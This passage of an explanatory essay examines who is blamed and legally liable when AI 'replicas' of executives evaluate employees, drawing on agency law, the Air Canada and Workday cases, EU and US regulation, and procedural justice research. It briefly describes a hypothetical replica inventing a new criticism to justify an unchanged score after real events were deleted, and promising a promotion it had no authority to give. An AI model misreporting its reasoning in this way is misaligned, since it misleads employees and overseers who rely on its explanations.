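People may still want to blame someone when there is no suitable culprit, a problem the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". According to Feier and colleagues, after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

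One reply to Matthias is that people can foresee the kind of error even if they can't foresee the particular one. Nobody at the hospital equipment company could have predicted the remark about bringing problems too quickly, but anyone who had read the research on AI graders would expect some unfounded criticism. Someone can therefore be held responsible for choosing to use the replica anyway.

A company can also decide in advance who will be responsible. Emma Wiles, a Boston University professor who studies AI and work, recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who is responsible if it does something wrong, according to Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026). The owner would answer even for what the agent does unsupervised. This deals with only part of accountability, since the officer could accept responsibility for the 3 out of 5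 and still be unable to explain it.

An experiment by Wiles and researchers at Boston Consulting Group shows why informal arrangements may not be enough. They asked about 1,200 managers and executives to review five documents containing errors. They told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. For most participants, the label made little difference. But among the 23% whose organisation charts already included AI agents, those who thought the work came from ALEX-3 found about 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from a tool. They were also more likely to ask someone else to check the work.

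ALEX-3 was supposed to be the reviewer's subordinate, whereas an executive replica imitates a superior. A personnel officer could find it even easier to see the replica's mistakes as someone else's responsibility, although Wiles's team did not test this.

Naming an owner can also go wrong if the company picks someone with little power. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

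Employees could easily blame the personnel officer who uploads the files and passes on the scores. They know her name and can find her desk, even if she has no authority to change a rating from the chief operating officer's replica. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people can be blamed in this way without having real power. In their experiment, a first player could hand the decision to an intermediary who had only two options, both unfair. People punished the first player less for doing this than for being unfair directly. They also punished the intermediary more, even though she could not have produced a fair result. They did not punish her more when she could only set off a random draw between the two options.

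Whoever is responsible for a replica therefore needs the power to inspect the evaluations it writes, overrule them and switch it off. The executive it copies is often the obvious choice, whatever the law says about the company's liability. But an executive who adopted a replica to save time may not want to read what it writes.

### Whether the executive's name keeps the blame with her

There is no known experiment in which researchers asked employees whom they would blame for a replica's evaluation. Earlier findings suggest two opposite effects of putting the executive's name on the evaluation.

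Giving a replica the executive's name could make it harder for her to shift blame. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the first players escaped punishment largely because there was someone else to punish who had made a choice and gained from it. A replica is not another person employees can be angry with. They hear the criticism in the executive's voice and may react as if she had said it.

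The nearest evidence is *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. In some versions Robin had used a standard language model, and in others one trained on Robin's earlier writing. If the post spread harmful disinformation, people in Britain, the United States and Singapore blamed Robin about equally in both cases. Chinese participants blamed Robin about five points more, on a 100-point scale, for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment for attitudes to technology and experience with AI. Using AI did not reduce blame in any of the three countries where the researchers could compare it with writing by hand, and in Britain it increased blame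 by more than ten points.

Robin looked at the post and chose to publish it, but an executive may never see what her replica tells a particular employee. Some employees would excuse the executive for that, and others would resent her for not bothering to look.

The name could also make blame easier to shift, because an executive can say that the software got her wrong. Sometimes this will be true, as it was for the project lead, but employees will find it hard to tell when it isn't. If she blamed a human deputy, he could tell people what she had asked him to do. With a replica, the best evidence against her might be its instructions and logs, which the company controls.

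An executive might also be able to take credit for her replica's encouraging comments while disowning its harsh ones. When Robin's post was helpful, people in Britain, the United States and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. In Britain and the United States, Robin got about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing the post unaided.

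Both effects could occur in the same case. An employee who receives a low rating from the replica might blame the executive at first, because the replica sounds like her, and then accept her explanation that the AI made a mistake. A company could limit this by having her agree in the mandate that the replica's evaluations count as hers until she withdraws them. She would then have to correct a mistaken rating rather than just blame the AI for it.

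That would be fair to a chief executive who commissioned her own replica and can shut it down. It would be much less fair to a division head whose employer built one from her messages and told her to accept it. She would be blamed because the replica carries her name, even though she had little control over it. She could become the moral crumple zone for a base model that somebody else chose.

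## Who is legally answerable for what the replica says

The company will usually be the first to be held liable for a replica's evaluation, whoever employees blame for it. The executive and the software's supplier may also be liable, but in fewer situations. No court is known to have ruled on an executive replica, so lawyers would have to argue from general rules about acting on someone else's behalf, cases about chatbots and hiring software, and new laws on automated decisions, some of which have not yet taken effect.

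### Whose statement it is

Agency law decides when one person's words or acts count as another's. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) sets out the test in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law. The principal must show that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent must agree or start doing the work. Software cannot agree to anything, and it has no money or legal duties of its own. The Restatement therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in an unforeseen way. Under this rule, a replica's comment is closer to a letter from its user than to a remark by a deputy.

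The company is usually legally answerable for what the replica says. At the hypothetical hospital equipment company, the replica spoke for the chief operating officer, who herself runs operations as the company's legal agent. The company deployed the replica and used its score, so the 3 out of 5 is the company's rating of the project lead, whether or not the officer ever saw it.

The questions lawyers ask about human agents are still useful here. One is what actual authority the agent has, meaning what the principal has told it to do, directly or by implication. If the company told its personnel department to get scores from the replica, those scores are authorised. The officer might not have been able to arrange this alone, because an agent generally can't hand over a task that calls for her own judgement unless her principal agrees. If the company's promotion policy said the chief operating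 officer must assess each candidate, the project lead could object that nobody had followed it.

Apparent authority depends on what someone could reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct. Suppose that, some months before the review, the replica had told the project lead, "Finish the northern hospitals and you'll be a programme manager by spring," and he had then turned down a job elsewhere. The company never allowed the replica to promise promotions. But if it had introduced the replica to staff as a way to talk to the chief operating officer, who can promise them, the project lead might reasonably have believed what he heard. His belief would be much harder to defend if a notice above every chat said that the replica could not make promises about jobs or pay. A restriction in an internal file he never saw would not help the company. He might still lose, because the promise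 is rather vague and courts are often reluctant to enforce vague promises.

A principal can also adopt a statement afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Suppose the company sends the officer a monthly list of her replica's evaluations. If she reads the score of 3 and the reason for it, and lets the personnel department file them, her silence could count as approval. It normally would not if she lacked important facts, for example because the list gave only the score. But if she knew she lacked them and approved the score anyway, a court could find that she had accepted the risk. Ratification must also cover the whole act, so she could not adopt the score and disown the reason. But this rule would not stop her from adopting the replica's kind evaluations and rejecting its harsh ones.

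These rules give an executive a reason not to read what her replica writes, but the company gains little from her ignorance because it had already authorised the scoring.

### What happened when Air Canada blamed its chatbot

A Canadian case shows how badly it can go when a company denies responsibility for its software. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

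Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

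A company that blamed its replica would probably do no better. An employee could also use the point about checking to argue that someone who gets an answer in the chief operating officer's name should not have to compare it with the staff handbook.

The decision has limited weight, however. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court decision. The airline sent an employee to represent it and never produced the contract terms it relied on. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a consumer, which differs from an employer's relationship with its staff. The chatbot had misstated a fixed policy, and Rivers could calculate the resulting loss exactly.

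The case would help the project lead more with the promised promotion than with the 3. Rivers took his test for negligent misrepresentation from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), in which Canada's Supreme Court held an employer liable for what a manager had told a candidate in a job interview. The manager had described a major project without mentioning that its funding was uncertain, and the candidate had moved across the country for the job. An employee who turned down an offer because of a replica's promise would have a similar complaint. The project lead would struggle to show that the 3 was untrue, because it is an opinion, and he did not act on it.

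### The company, the executive and the personnel department

A company can be responsible for an evaluation without having broken the law. In the United States, an employer may generally give a harsh or mistaken rating unless doing so discriminates, breaches a contract or violates another specific rule. Discrimination law would not help the project lead if the strict scoring that kept him from being promoted affected everyone equally.

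Discrimination law might help employees if the replica marked down women or older workers. Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, prohibits some practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. This kind of claim, known as disparate impact, suits software better than one that depends on intent. Chang describes the federal government's retreat from such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April directed agencies to give disparate impact low priority. Neither step changed the statute, so employees can still sue.

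The company could not easily avoid liability by pointing to the personnel officer who approved the score. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), which Chang cites, the Supreme Court held that a manager's own judgement does not necessarily break the link between a biased subordinate's act and a dismissal. That case concerned a supervisor who meant to do harm, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to a replica. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

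The executive faces much less legal risk. In *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII, partly because most have limited resources. Employees may blame the executive because her name is on the rating, but she would not owe damages under Title VII. She could still be liable for her own conduct under other laws. For example, if she knew that her replica was falsely telling managers that an employee had stolen equipment and let it continue, the employee might be able to sue her for defamation.

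An employee would sue the company rather than its personnel department, because the department is not a separate legal person and what its staff do in their jobs generally counts as the company's act. The department probably holds the file that the replica read and the record of who approved the score. Without these, neither side could show how the company reached its decision.

### When the supplier may be liable

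Suppliers of personnel software usually say that employers make the decisions. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing that argument. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software, and every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Title VII and similar laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

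Judge Rita Lin, in California, let the argument proceed in July 2024. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. But she reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants and moving others forward. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over forty. Despite the title of Chang's essay, the alleged agent is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages, and not its software, which has no legal standing of its own.

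In her most recent ruling on Workday's liability, on 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law even where the applicants and jobs were outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software weeds out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

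On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated.

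*Mobley* concerns job applicants, but the statutes also cover promotion, so an employee could try the same argument against a replica's supplier. Much would depend on Lin's distinction between software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" and software that takes part in the decision. The supplier could argue that its replica only applies the executive's criteria. That defence weakens the more the base model fills gaps in her record, as it did in the project lead's case.

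More than one supplier may be involved. Chang's proposal, which is not settled law, is to sort them by how much of the decision the employer has handed over. By that measure, a firm that sets up a replica to score staff resembles Workday. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not an agent, because it has no agreement to act on the employer's behalf. The supplier of a replica whose scores go to a human reviewer falls in between, and Chang would treat it as an agent if reviewers almost never overrule the scores.

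Chang also discusses *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information, which the journalist recognised as wrong within about an hour and a half. In Chang's view, the journalist remained the decision maker because they chose the question and judged the answer. That defence would be harder for a supplier to make if a personnel officer believed a replica's false reason and filed it.

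A contract between the employer and the supplier can settle which of them finally pays. Either may agree to cover the other's losses, but this does not limit whom the employee can sue.

### Laws on automated evaluation

Newer laws regulate automated evaluation directly. Most apply based on how the replica's output is used, so a comment that no law on automated decisions covers at first may be covered once a manager uses it in a review.

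| Law | Status in early December 2026 | A score used for pay, promotion or dismissal | Informal feedback that only the employee sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Covered | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act: disclosure duties | In force | Covered | Covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Covered if the decision is effectively automatic | Not covered |
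| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | Covered for platform workers | Partly covered for platform workers |
| California civil rights regulations | In force | Covered | Not covered |
| California privacy regulations | Duties start on 1 January 2027 | Covered if software largely replaces human judgement | Not covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it | Covered if the score materially influences the decision | Not covered |
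| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI rules in force | Covered | Not covered |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate workers as "high-risk", so companies that use them must take certain precautions. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Private employers' systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a replica in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Replacing the replica's base model could alter how strictly it scores workers, but it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change.

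The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are the most useful source on informal feedback. They classify systematic performance evaluation as high-risk even if it does not affect pay or hours. Their examples include appraisals that feed directly into employee files, and they count failing to promote someone as a decision. They would clearly cover the project lead's 3.

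Under the draft, a system that supports workers in their tasks and reports only to them is not high-risk, unless the employer designed it to push them into higher output. An example is software that compares a worker's sales results with the company average and shows the comparison only to that worker. If SMBC Group offered its president's replica to staff in Europe to comment bluntly on their slides, the replica would probably not be high-risk either, provided that nobody else saw the comments. The bank would find it much harder to argue that the replica was exempt if supervisors could read the conversations.

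Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the Commission's draft. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so a replica that rates staff is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

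Once the duties apply, an employer will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played. A company that builds a replica for its own use will take on the heavier duties of a provider, including risk management and technical documentation.

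The Act's disclosure rules already cover casual feedback as well as formal decisions. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people talking to an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. A company that uses a realistic synthetic voice or video of a real person must disclose that it is artificial by the time people first see or hear it. If Sam Sidhu's clone opened an investor call in the EU today, the bank would have to tell the analysts at the start. Providers must also mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Those with systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains.

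The Act has also banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A video replica is therefore not allowed to analyze an employee's face to judge how much its criticism has upset him.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has since 2018 given people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A missed promotion is probably significant enough to qualify, but a comment on slides is not. The article makes exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. If an employer relies on a contract or consent, the employee can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a person to intervene.

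An employer can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone sign the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. If the hospital equipment company's personnel department turned down everyone with a 3, the replica's score could also be an automated decision. The 2026 changes to the AI Act did not change Article 22, although the Commission had separately proposed rewording it in November 2025.

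Data protection law still applies in part to informal comments. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By that reasoning, an employee could ask the company for a copy of what a replica wrote about his work.

The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing apps. Platforms must tell them about automated systems that monitor or evaluate their work, and a human must make any decision to suspend or end their account. A replica of Dara Khosrowshahi that judged drivers in the EU would probably come under these rules, but the rules would not protect the Uber office staff who rehearse presentations with "Dara AI".

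#### California, Colorado and Illinois

California's civil rights regulations have applied since October 2025 to automated systems that make or assist decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and other employment benefits. They prohibit discrimination through such systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They also define an employer's agent as someone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. Chang sees this definition as support for the theory in *Mobley*. The regulations do not cover informal feedback until it contributes to a decision about an employment benefit.

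Separate privacy regulations in California will require larger businesses to give notice before they use automated tools for significant decisions about workers and, in some cases, to offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person. These duties apply only where software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement, so they probably would not apply if a manager properly considered a replica's score before deciding.

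Colorado uses a broader test. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, which covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision". A legal challenge from the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm Proskauer advises employers to check the tools they use for performance management as well as those for promotion and pay. The law would not cover a replica's private comment, but it might if a manager relied on that comment when setting a bonus.

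Employees in Colorado will be able to correct inaccurate personal information after an adverse decision and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. They will not be able to sue under the law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as the privacy organisation EPIC points out.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on decisions such as promotion, discipline, dismissal and selection for training. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. The law could therefore cover a replica's informal comments if the company used them to choose who went on a leadership course.

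### What a mandate should specify

Because informal feedback may not stay informal, a company needs a written mandate that limits what the replica may say and where its comments may go. The mandate resembles a power of attorney, but the replica cannot owe anyone a duty under it, so engineers have to build those limits into the software and managers have to follow them. Both the company and the executive should sign, since the statements are legally the company's and the replica uses the executive's name, face and voice.

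The scope should be narrow enough for someone to tell when the replica has exceeded it, such as "comment on draft presentations when employees in the operations division ask" rather than "support staff development", which would permit almost anything. The mandate should also name the countries where the replica may operate, because their rules differ, and state who can see its output.

The excluded decisions should include formal ratings, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal, as well as any promise about them. The company should also forbid managers from copying the replica's comments into reviews. Otherwise, a remark about an analyst's commercial judgement could still reach her record, as in the earlier example. Employees need to know about the exclusions because apparent authority depends on what the company has led them to believe.

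The mandate should also name the person who is answerable for the replica and confirm that they can overrule it. If it names only "the personnel department", an employee will not know whom to ask. Naming a person does not transfer the company's legal liability to them. However, if that person can read every conversation, the feedback no longer goes only to the employee, and the replica may become high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. One solution is to let the person see a conversation only when the employee reports it, and otherwise to test the replica with invented cases.

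The mandate should expire on a fixed date or when the company changes the base model, whichever comes first. Before signing again, the executive should see examples of the replica's current evaluations. The replica should stop automatically if nobody renews the mandate.

The mandate should also end on the day the executive leaves. Suppose the chief operating officer joins a competitor in March, and her replica is still commenting on project plans in April. The company is still answerable for the comments, but she no longer has any reason to explain or correct them, and her successor may want the staff to do something quite different. The company must also tell employees that the mandate has ended, because apparent authority can continue until they have reason to know that.

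An executive may also want to withdraw consent while she still works for the company. Owning her work emails does not automatically give the company the right to use her face and voice. Since 2025, California law has restricted contract terms that let a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness do work they would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica and the person had no lawyer or union to represent them. Lawmakers had performers in mind, and it is unclear how far the rule protects executives. It would not cover a replica that only writes text.

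In the EU, people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants. That doubt applies especially to a division head whose employer has told her to accept a replica. A mandate should let her withdraw her consent without giving a reason or risking her job.

Withdrawal is technically simple if the replica uses a searchable archive, because the company can delete the archive. If engineers have fine-tuned a model on the executive's words, they must retire that model too. But deleting everything at once could prevent employees from finding out why they received a particular evaluation, and might break California's four-year rule on records. The mandate could require the company to keep a locked copy, use it only to answer challenges to past evaluations, and destroy it on a set date.

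Employees do not need to read the whole document. At the hospital equipment company, a notice above the chat might say:

> This is an AI replica of our chief operating officer. It can comment on your draft presentations and project plans. Only you can see its comments unless you report one. It cannot rate you, approve anything or make promises about your job or pay. Maria Lund in operations is answerable for what it says and can correct it. It will stop on 30 June 2027, or sooner if the chief operating officer leaves or withdraws her consent.

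Under those terms, the personnel department could not have asked the replica to score the project lead at all.

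## What procedural justice research says about being evaluated

An employee may find an evaluation unfair even if it is lawful. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people accept some unwelcome decisions and resent others. They use the term procedural justice for how fair people think the process was, and distributive justice for how fair they think the outcome was. Nearly all of this research concerns human judges and managers, so applying it to an AI replica requires some inference.

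### Having a say

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker did much of the early work, using simulated legal disputes. Bobocel and Gosse's history of the field, *Procedural Justice* (2015), explains that Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process, meaning the chance to present evidence, from control over the verdict. Disputants preferred procedures that let them present their own case, even when a third party decided it, because they thought these procedures were fairer. Later researchers called this input "voice" and have repeatedly found that it makes people more willing to accept a decision, including one that goes against them.

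Thibaut and Walker believed that people want voice because it may get them a better result. The project lead in the hypothetical case had some voice, since the chief operating officer's replica read his self-assessment. But he could not answer the replica's complaint that he brought problems to her too quickly, because he learned of it only when he got his score. If someone had asked him, he would have explained that she had told all project leads to report late deliveries. That might have kept the complaint off his record, but it probably would not have got him promoted, because the late deliveries had little effect on his score.

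### Leventhal's six criteria

Voice does not make up for a biased judge or inaccurate records. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria by which people might judge a procedure. He was mostly speculating, but later studies supported his list. In one, managers described fair and unfair performance evaluations they had received. They mentioned two of his criteria, consistent standards and the ability to appeal, as well as two-way communication.

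| Criterion | What it requires | The replica's evaluation of the project lead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules for everyone and over time | All candidates face the same model and records, but a software update could change the standard |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions | The replica gains nothing from a low score, but its base model has a preconception about good managers |
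| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | The file lacks the officer's spoken instruction |
| Correctability | A way to reverse wrong decisions | The personnel officer may have no authority to change the score |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | Nobody asked the project leads what the replica should look for |
| Ethicality | Compatibility with people's moral values | The replica relied on a memo that the officer had worded to protect a colleague's privacy |

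Consistency is the strongest reason to consider the replica fair. It has no favourites, and it treats the twentieth file of the day the same as the first. But it can make the same mistake about everybody. If it criticised every project lead who had followed the officer's instruction, they could compare reviews and find no sign of favouritism. Employees can often see whether a rule applies to all of them, but only the company's records would show whether it was really the officer's rule.

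Leventhal's second criterion is that procedures should prevent both favouritism and "blind allegiance to narrow preconceptions". The second phrase describes the base model's representation of a good manager fairly well. A company that replaced a resentful supervisor with a replica would remove the bias caused by resentment but might introduce bias from the base model's preconceptions.

### Standing, respect and reasons

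In 1988 the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler objected that earlier theories treated people as too self-interested. In their view, people also judge from a procedure how much their group values them, so being heard can matter even to someone who expects to lose. They later used this idea to explain how authorities gain legitimacy. People look for neutrality, good intentions towards them, and treatment that recognises their standing, such as politeness and respect for their rights. In an early study of encounters with the police, citizens were more satisfied if officers took their request for help seriously, whatever the outcome.

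Employees could take a replica as a sign of either high or low standing. A project lead who would never get an hour with the chief operating officer might feel included if he can talk to a version of her at any time. He might also conclude that his promotion was not worth ten minutes of her time. He could hardly avoid that conclusion if she reviewed candidates for senior posts herself and left the project leads to her replica.

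The management researchers Bies and Moag wrote in 1986 that people also judge how a decision maker treats them while carrying out the procedure. They derived four criteria from MBA students' accounts of looking for jobs: truthfulness, respect, proper questions and a justification for the decision.

A replica can always be polite and give reasons for its decisions. Those reasons may matter a lot, because employees often know little about how their company makes decisions. According to *How Can Explanations Be Used*, researchers have suggested that employees may judge fairness mainly, or even only, by the explanation a leader gives. In an experiment by Bies and Shapiro, MBA students judged a manager's questionable conduct more favourably when they read an excuse for it.

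Truthfulness is harder for a replica. The sentence "He brings problems to me too quickly" describes an irritation the officer never felt, in a review of a file she never opened. It would be untrue even if the project lead deserved his 3.

In *Justice at the Millennium*, Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) combined 183 studies to measure how much each of these ideas explains how fair people think procedures are. Process control accounted for 26% of the variation. Adding Leventhal's criteria raised this to 47%, and adding respectful treatment and explanation raised it to 53%. Once the researchers also allowed for how fair people thought the outcome was, process control had almost no separate effect, whereas Leventhal's criteria and respectful treatment still had clear ones. Because the ideas overlap, this does not make voice useless, but a company should not expect adding a comment box to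 its replica to help much if it ignores the replica's other faults.

### Due process in performance appraisal

In 1992 Folger, Konovsky and Cropanzano applied the legal idea of due process to performance appraisal. Their model requires adequate notice, a fair hearing and judgement based on evidence.

Pichler, Beenan and Wood explain in *Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions* (2018) that adequate notice means employees know the standards and get frequent feedback. A replica could help with the feedback because, like SMBC Group's, it can comment on a draft at any hour. But Pichler and colleagues suggest that the effect of frequent feedback depends partly on whether employees know the standards. The project lead was worse off than someone given no notice, because the officer had told him to do what her replica criticised.

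A fair hearing lets an employee respond to a proposed rating before it becomes final. The company could hold one in the replica's chat window, but someone would have to decide whether the employee's account was true. A project lead might cite an instruction the officer gave him about late deliveries. She would remember giving it, but a replica with no record of it could only take his word or disregard him.

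Judgement based on evidence means applying the standards to what the employee did. The replica also did badly on this. When the engineer deleted two real events from the file, the score usually stayed the same and the replica produced a new criticism to justify the score.

The best evidence for the model is a field experiment by Taylor, Tracy and colleagues (1995), in *Due Process in Performance Appraisal*. They randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers to a due-process system or the existing one. Employees in the due-process group received lower ratings, but they thought the system was fairer and their appraisals more accurate, had a better opinion of their managers and were more inclined to stay. Their managers also liked the system, and reported that they were better able to resolve work problems and distorted ratings less to serve their own interests.

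This result is impressive because the employees received lower ratings, and people generally prefer a system that rates them highly. The ratings may have been lower simply because managers stopped inflating them to avoid arguments. But the experiment measured how accurate employees thought their appraisals were, not how accurate they actually were. It also tested the due-process system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a replica that gave good notice but no hearing would bring any of the benefits.

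Some of those benefits may depend on the manager taking part. A hearing with the project lead would have reminded the officer of her instruction, and she might have asked why deliveries were still late. If her replica held the hearing, she would save an hour but know less about her own operations.

Another field experiment, *Procedural justice and performance appraisal* (1993), added elements of fair procedure to an appraisal system that had lacked them. Employees became more satisfied with the system, but the theoretical model meant to explain the improvement did not fit the data. A company designing a replica therefore has good reason to include these elements but cannot be sure which matter most.

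Executives may not see the need for any of them. *Managers' reactions to procedurally just performance management systems* (Taylor, Masterson and colleagues, 1998) found that managers welcomed a fairer system more if they thought their own latest evaluation had been unfair. An executive with no such grievance might be quicker to approve a replica that rates people without giving them a hearing.

### What makes employees accept a rating

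Colquitt and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each kind of fairness and people's reactions. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| What people considered fair | Satisfaction with the outcome | Opinion of the person in authority |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| The procedure | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| How respectfully they were treated | 0.19 | 0.57 |
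| The explanation they received | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Respectful treatment and explanations are linked much more strongly to people's opinion of their boss than to their satisfaction with the result. A courteous replica might therefore protect an executive's reputation among the people it gives low ratings, without making them any happier with those ratings.

The relationship between the two people may matter even more. *The social context of performance appraisal and appraisal reactions* (2012), a meta-analysis, found that employees' reactions were more closely related to the quality of their relationship with the rater than to their participation or even the rating itself. Relationship quality meant satisfaction with the supervisor, support and trust. These are correlations, and people may like a supervisor because they were rated well. Still, the project lead has no such history with the replica.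 If he trusts the officer, some of that trust may carry over to the replica, but none of these studies tested that.

Employees are often disappointed with their ratings, whoever gives them. A separate study by Taylor followed employees through the introduction of a new appraisal system. Most had expected a higher rating than they got, and most of those blamed their supervisor, the organisation or the system. This did not change their attitudes or how hard they said they worked. But high performers became much less satisfied with their supervisors immediately after the ratings and bonuses, while low performers had become more satisfied, particularly after setting goals. A replica could disappoint high performers even more if, like many of the models that graded essays, it rarely gives top marks.

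### Being heard by someone who can act

A replica can listen to every employee for as long as they like, which no executive could do. But people also want to influence the decision and to know that someone in authority takes them seriously. Telling a replica about a problem achieves neither if nobody with the power to act finds out.

Two laboratory experiments in *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* compared people who could give their views before a decision with people who could give them only after it was final. Those who spoke afterwards reacted more negatively and were more willing to withdraw, but only when the leader was highly confident. A replica of a decisive executive will probably sound confident too, so employees might particularly resent being asked for their views after it had decided their score.

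*When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two further laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. An employee might tell a replica more than he would tell the executive because he finds it less intimidating, or tell it nothing because he sees no point.

Some researchers call it "pseudo voice" when a manager asks for employees' views without intending to consider them. In a survey at a Dutch healthcare organisation, 137 employees rated how much say they had, how far their manager disregarded their input and how often they spoke up. Those who had more say spoke up more, but this link was weaker among employees who felt disregarded. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. The survey could not establish causation, and few employees felt badly ignored, with an average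 disregard rating of 2.1 on a seven-point scale. The 14 managers who answered the same questions gave an average of 2.5, so employees may not have noticed all of the disregard.

A replica could make it even harder for employees to notice when their views are ignored. It can thank an employee, summarise his objection accurately and assure him that it has considered his views, whether or not they affect the decision.

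Employees may find out eventually. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) summarises research from the business school HEC Paris on "voice veneer", in which an employer appears to value employees' input while sidelining those who speak up. Puppeteers at Disney's California theme parks campaigned for better conditions after the company switched to cheaper, less comfortable puppets. Disney agreed to a labour contract but phased out the puppet shows instead of carrying it out.

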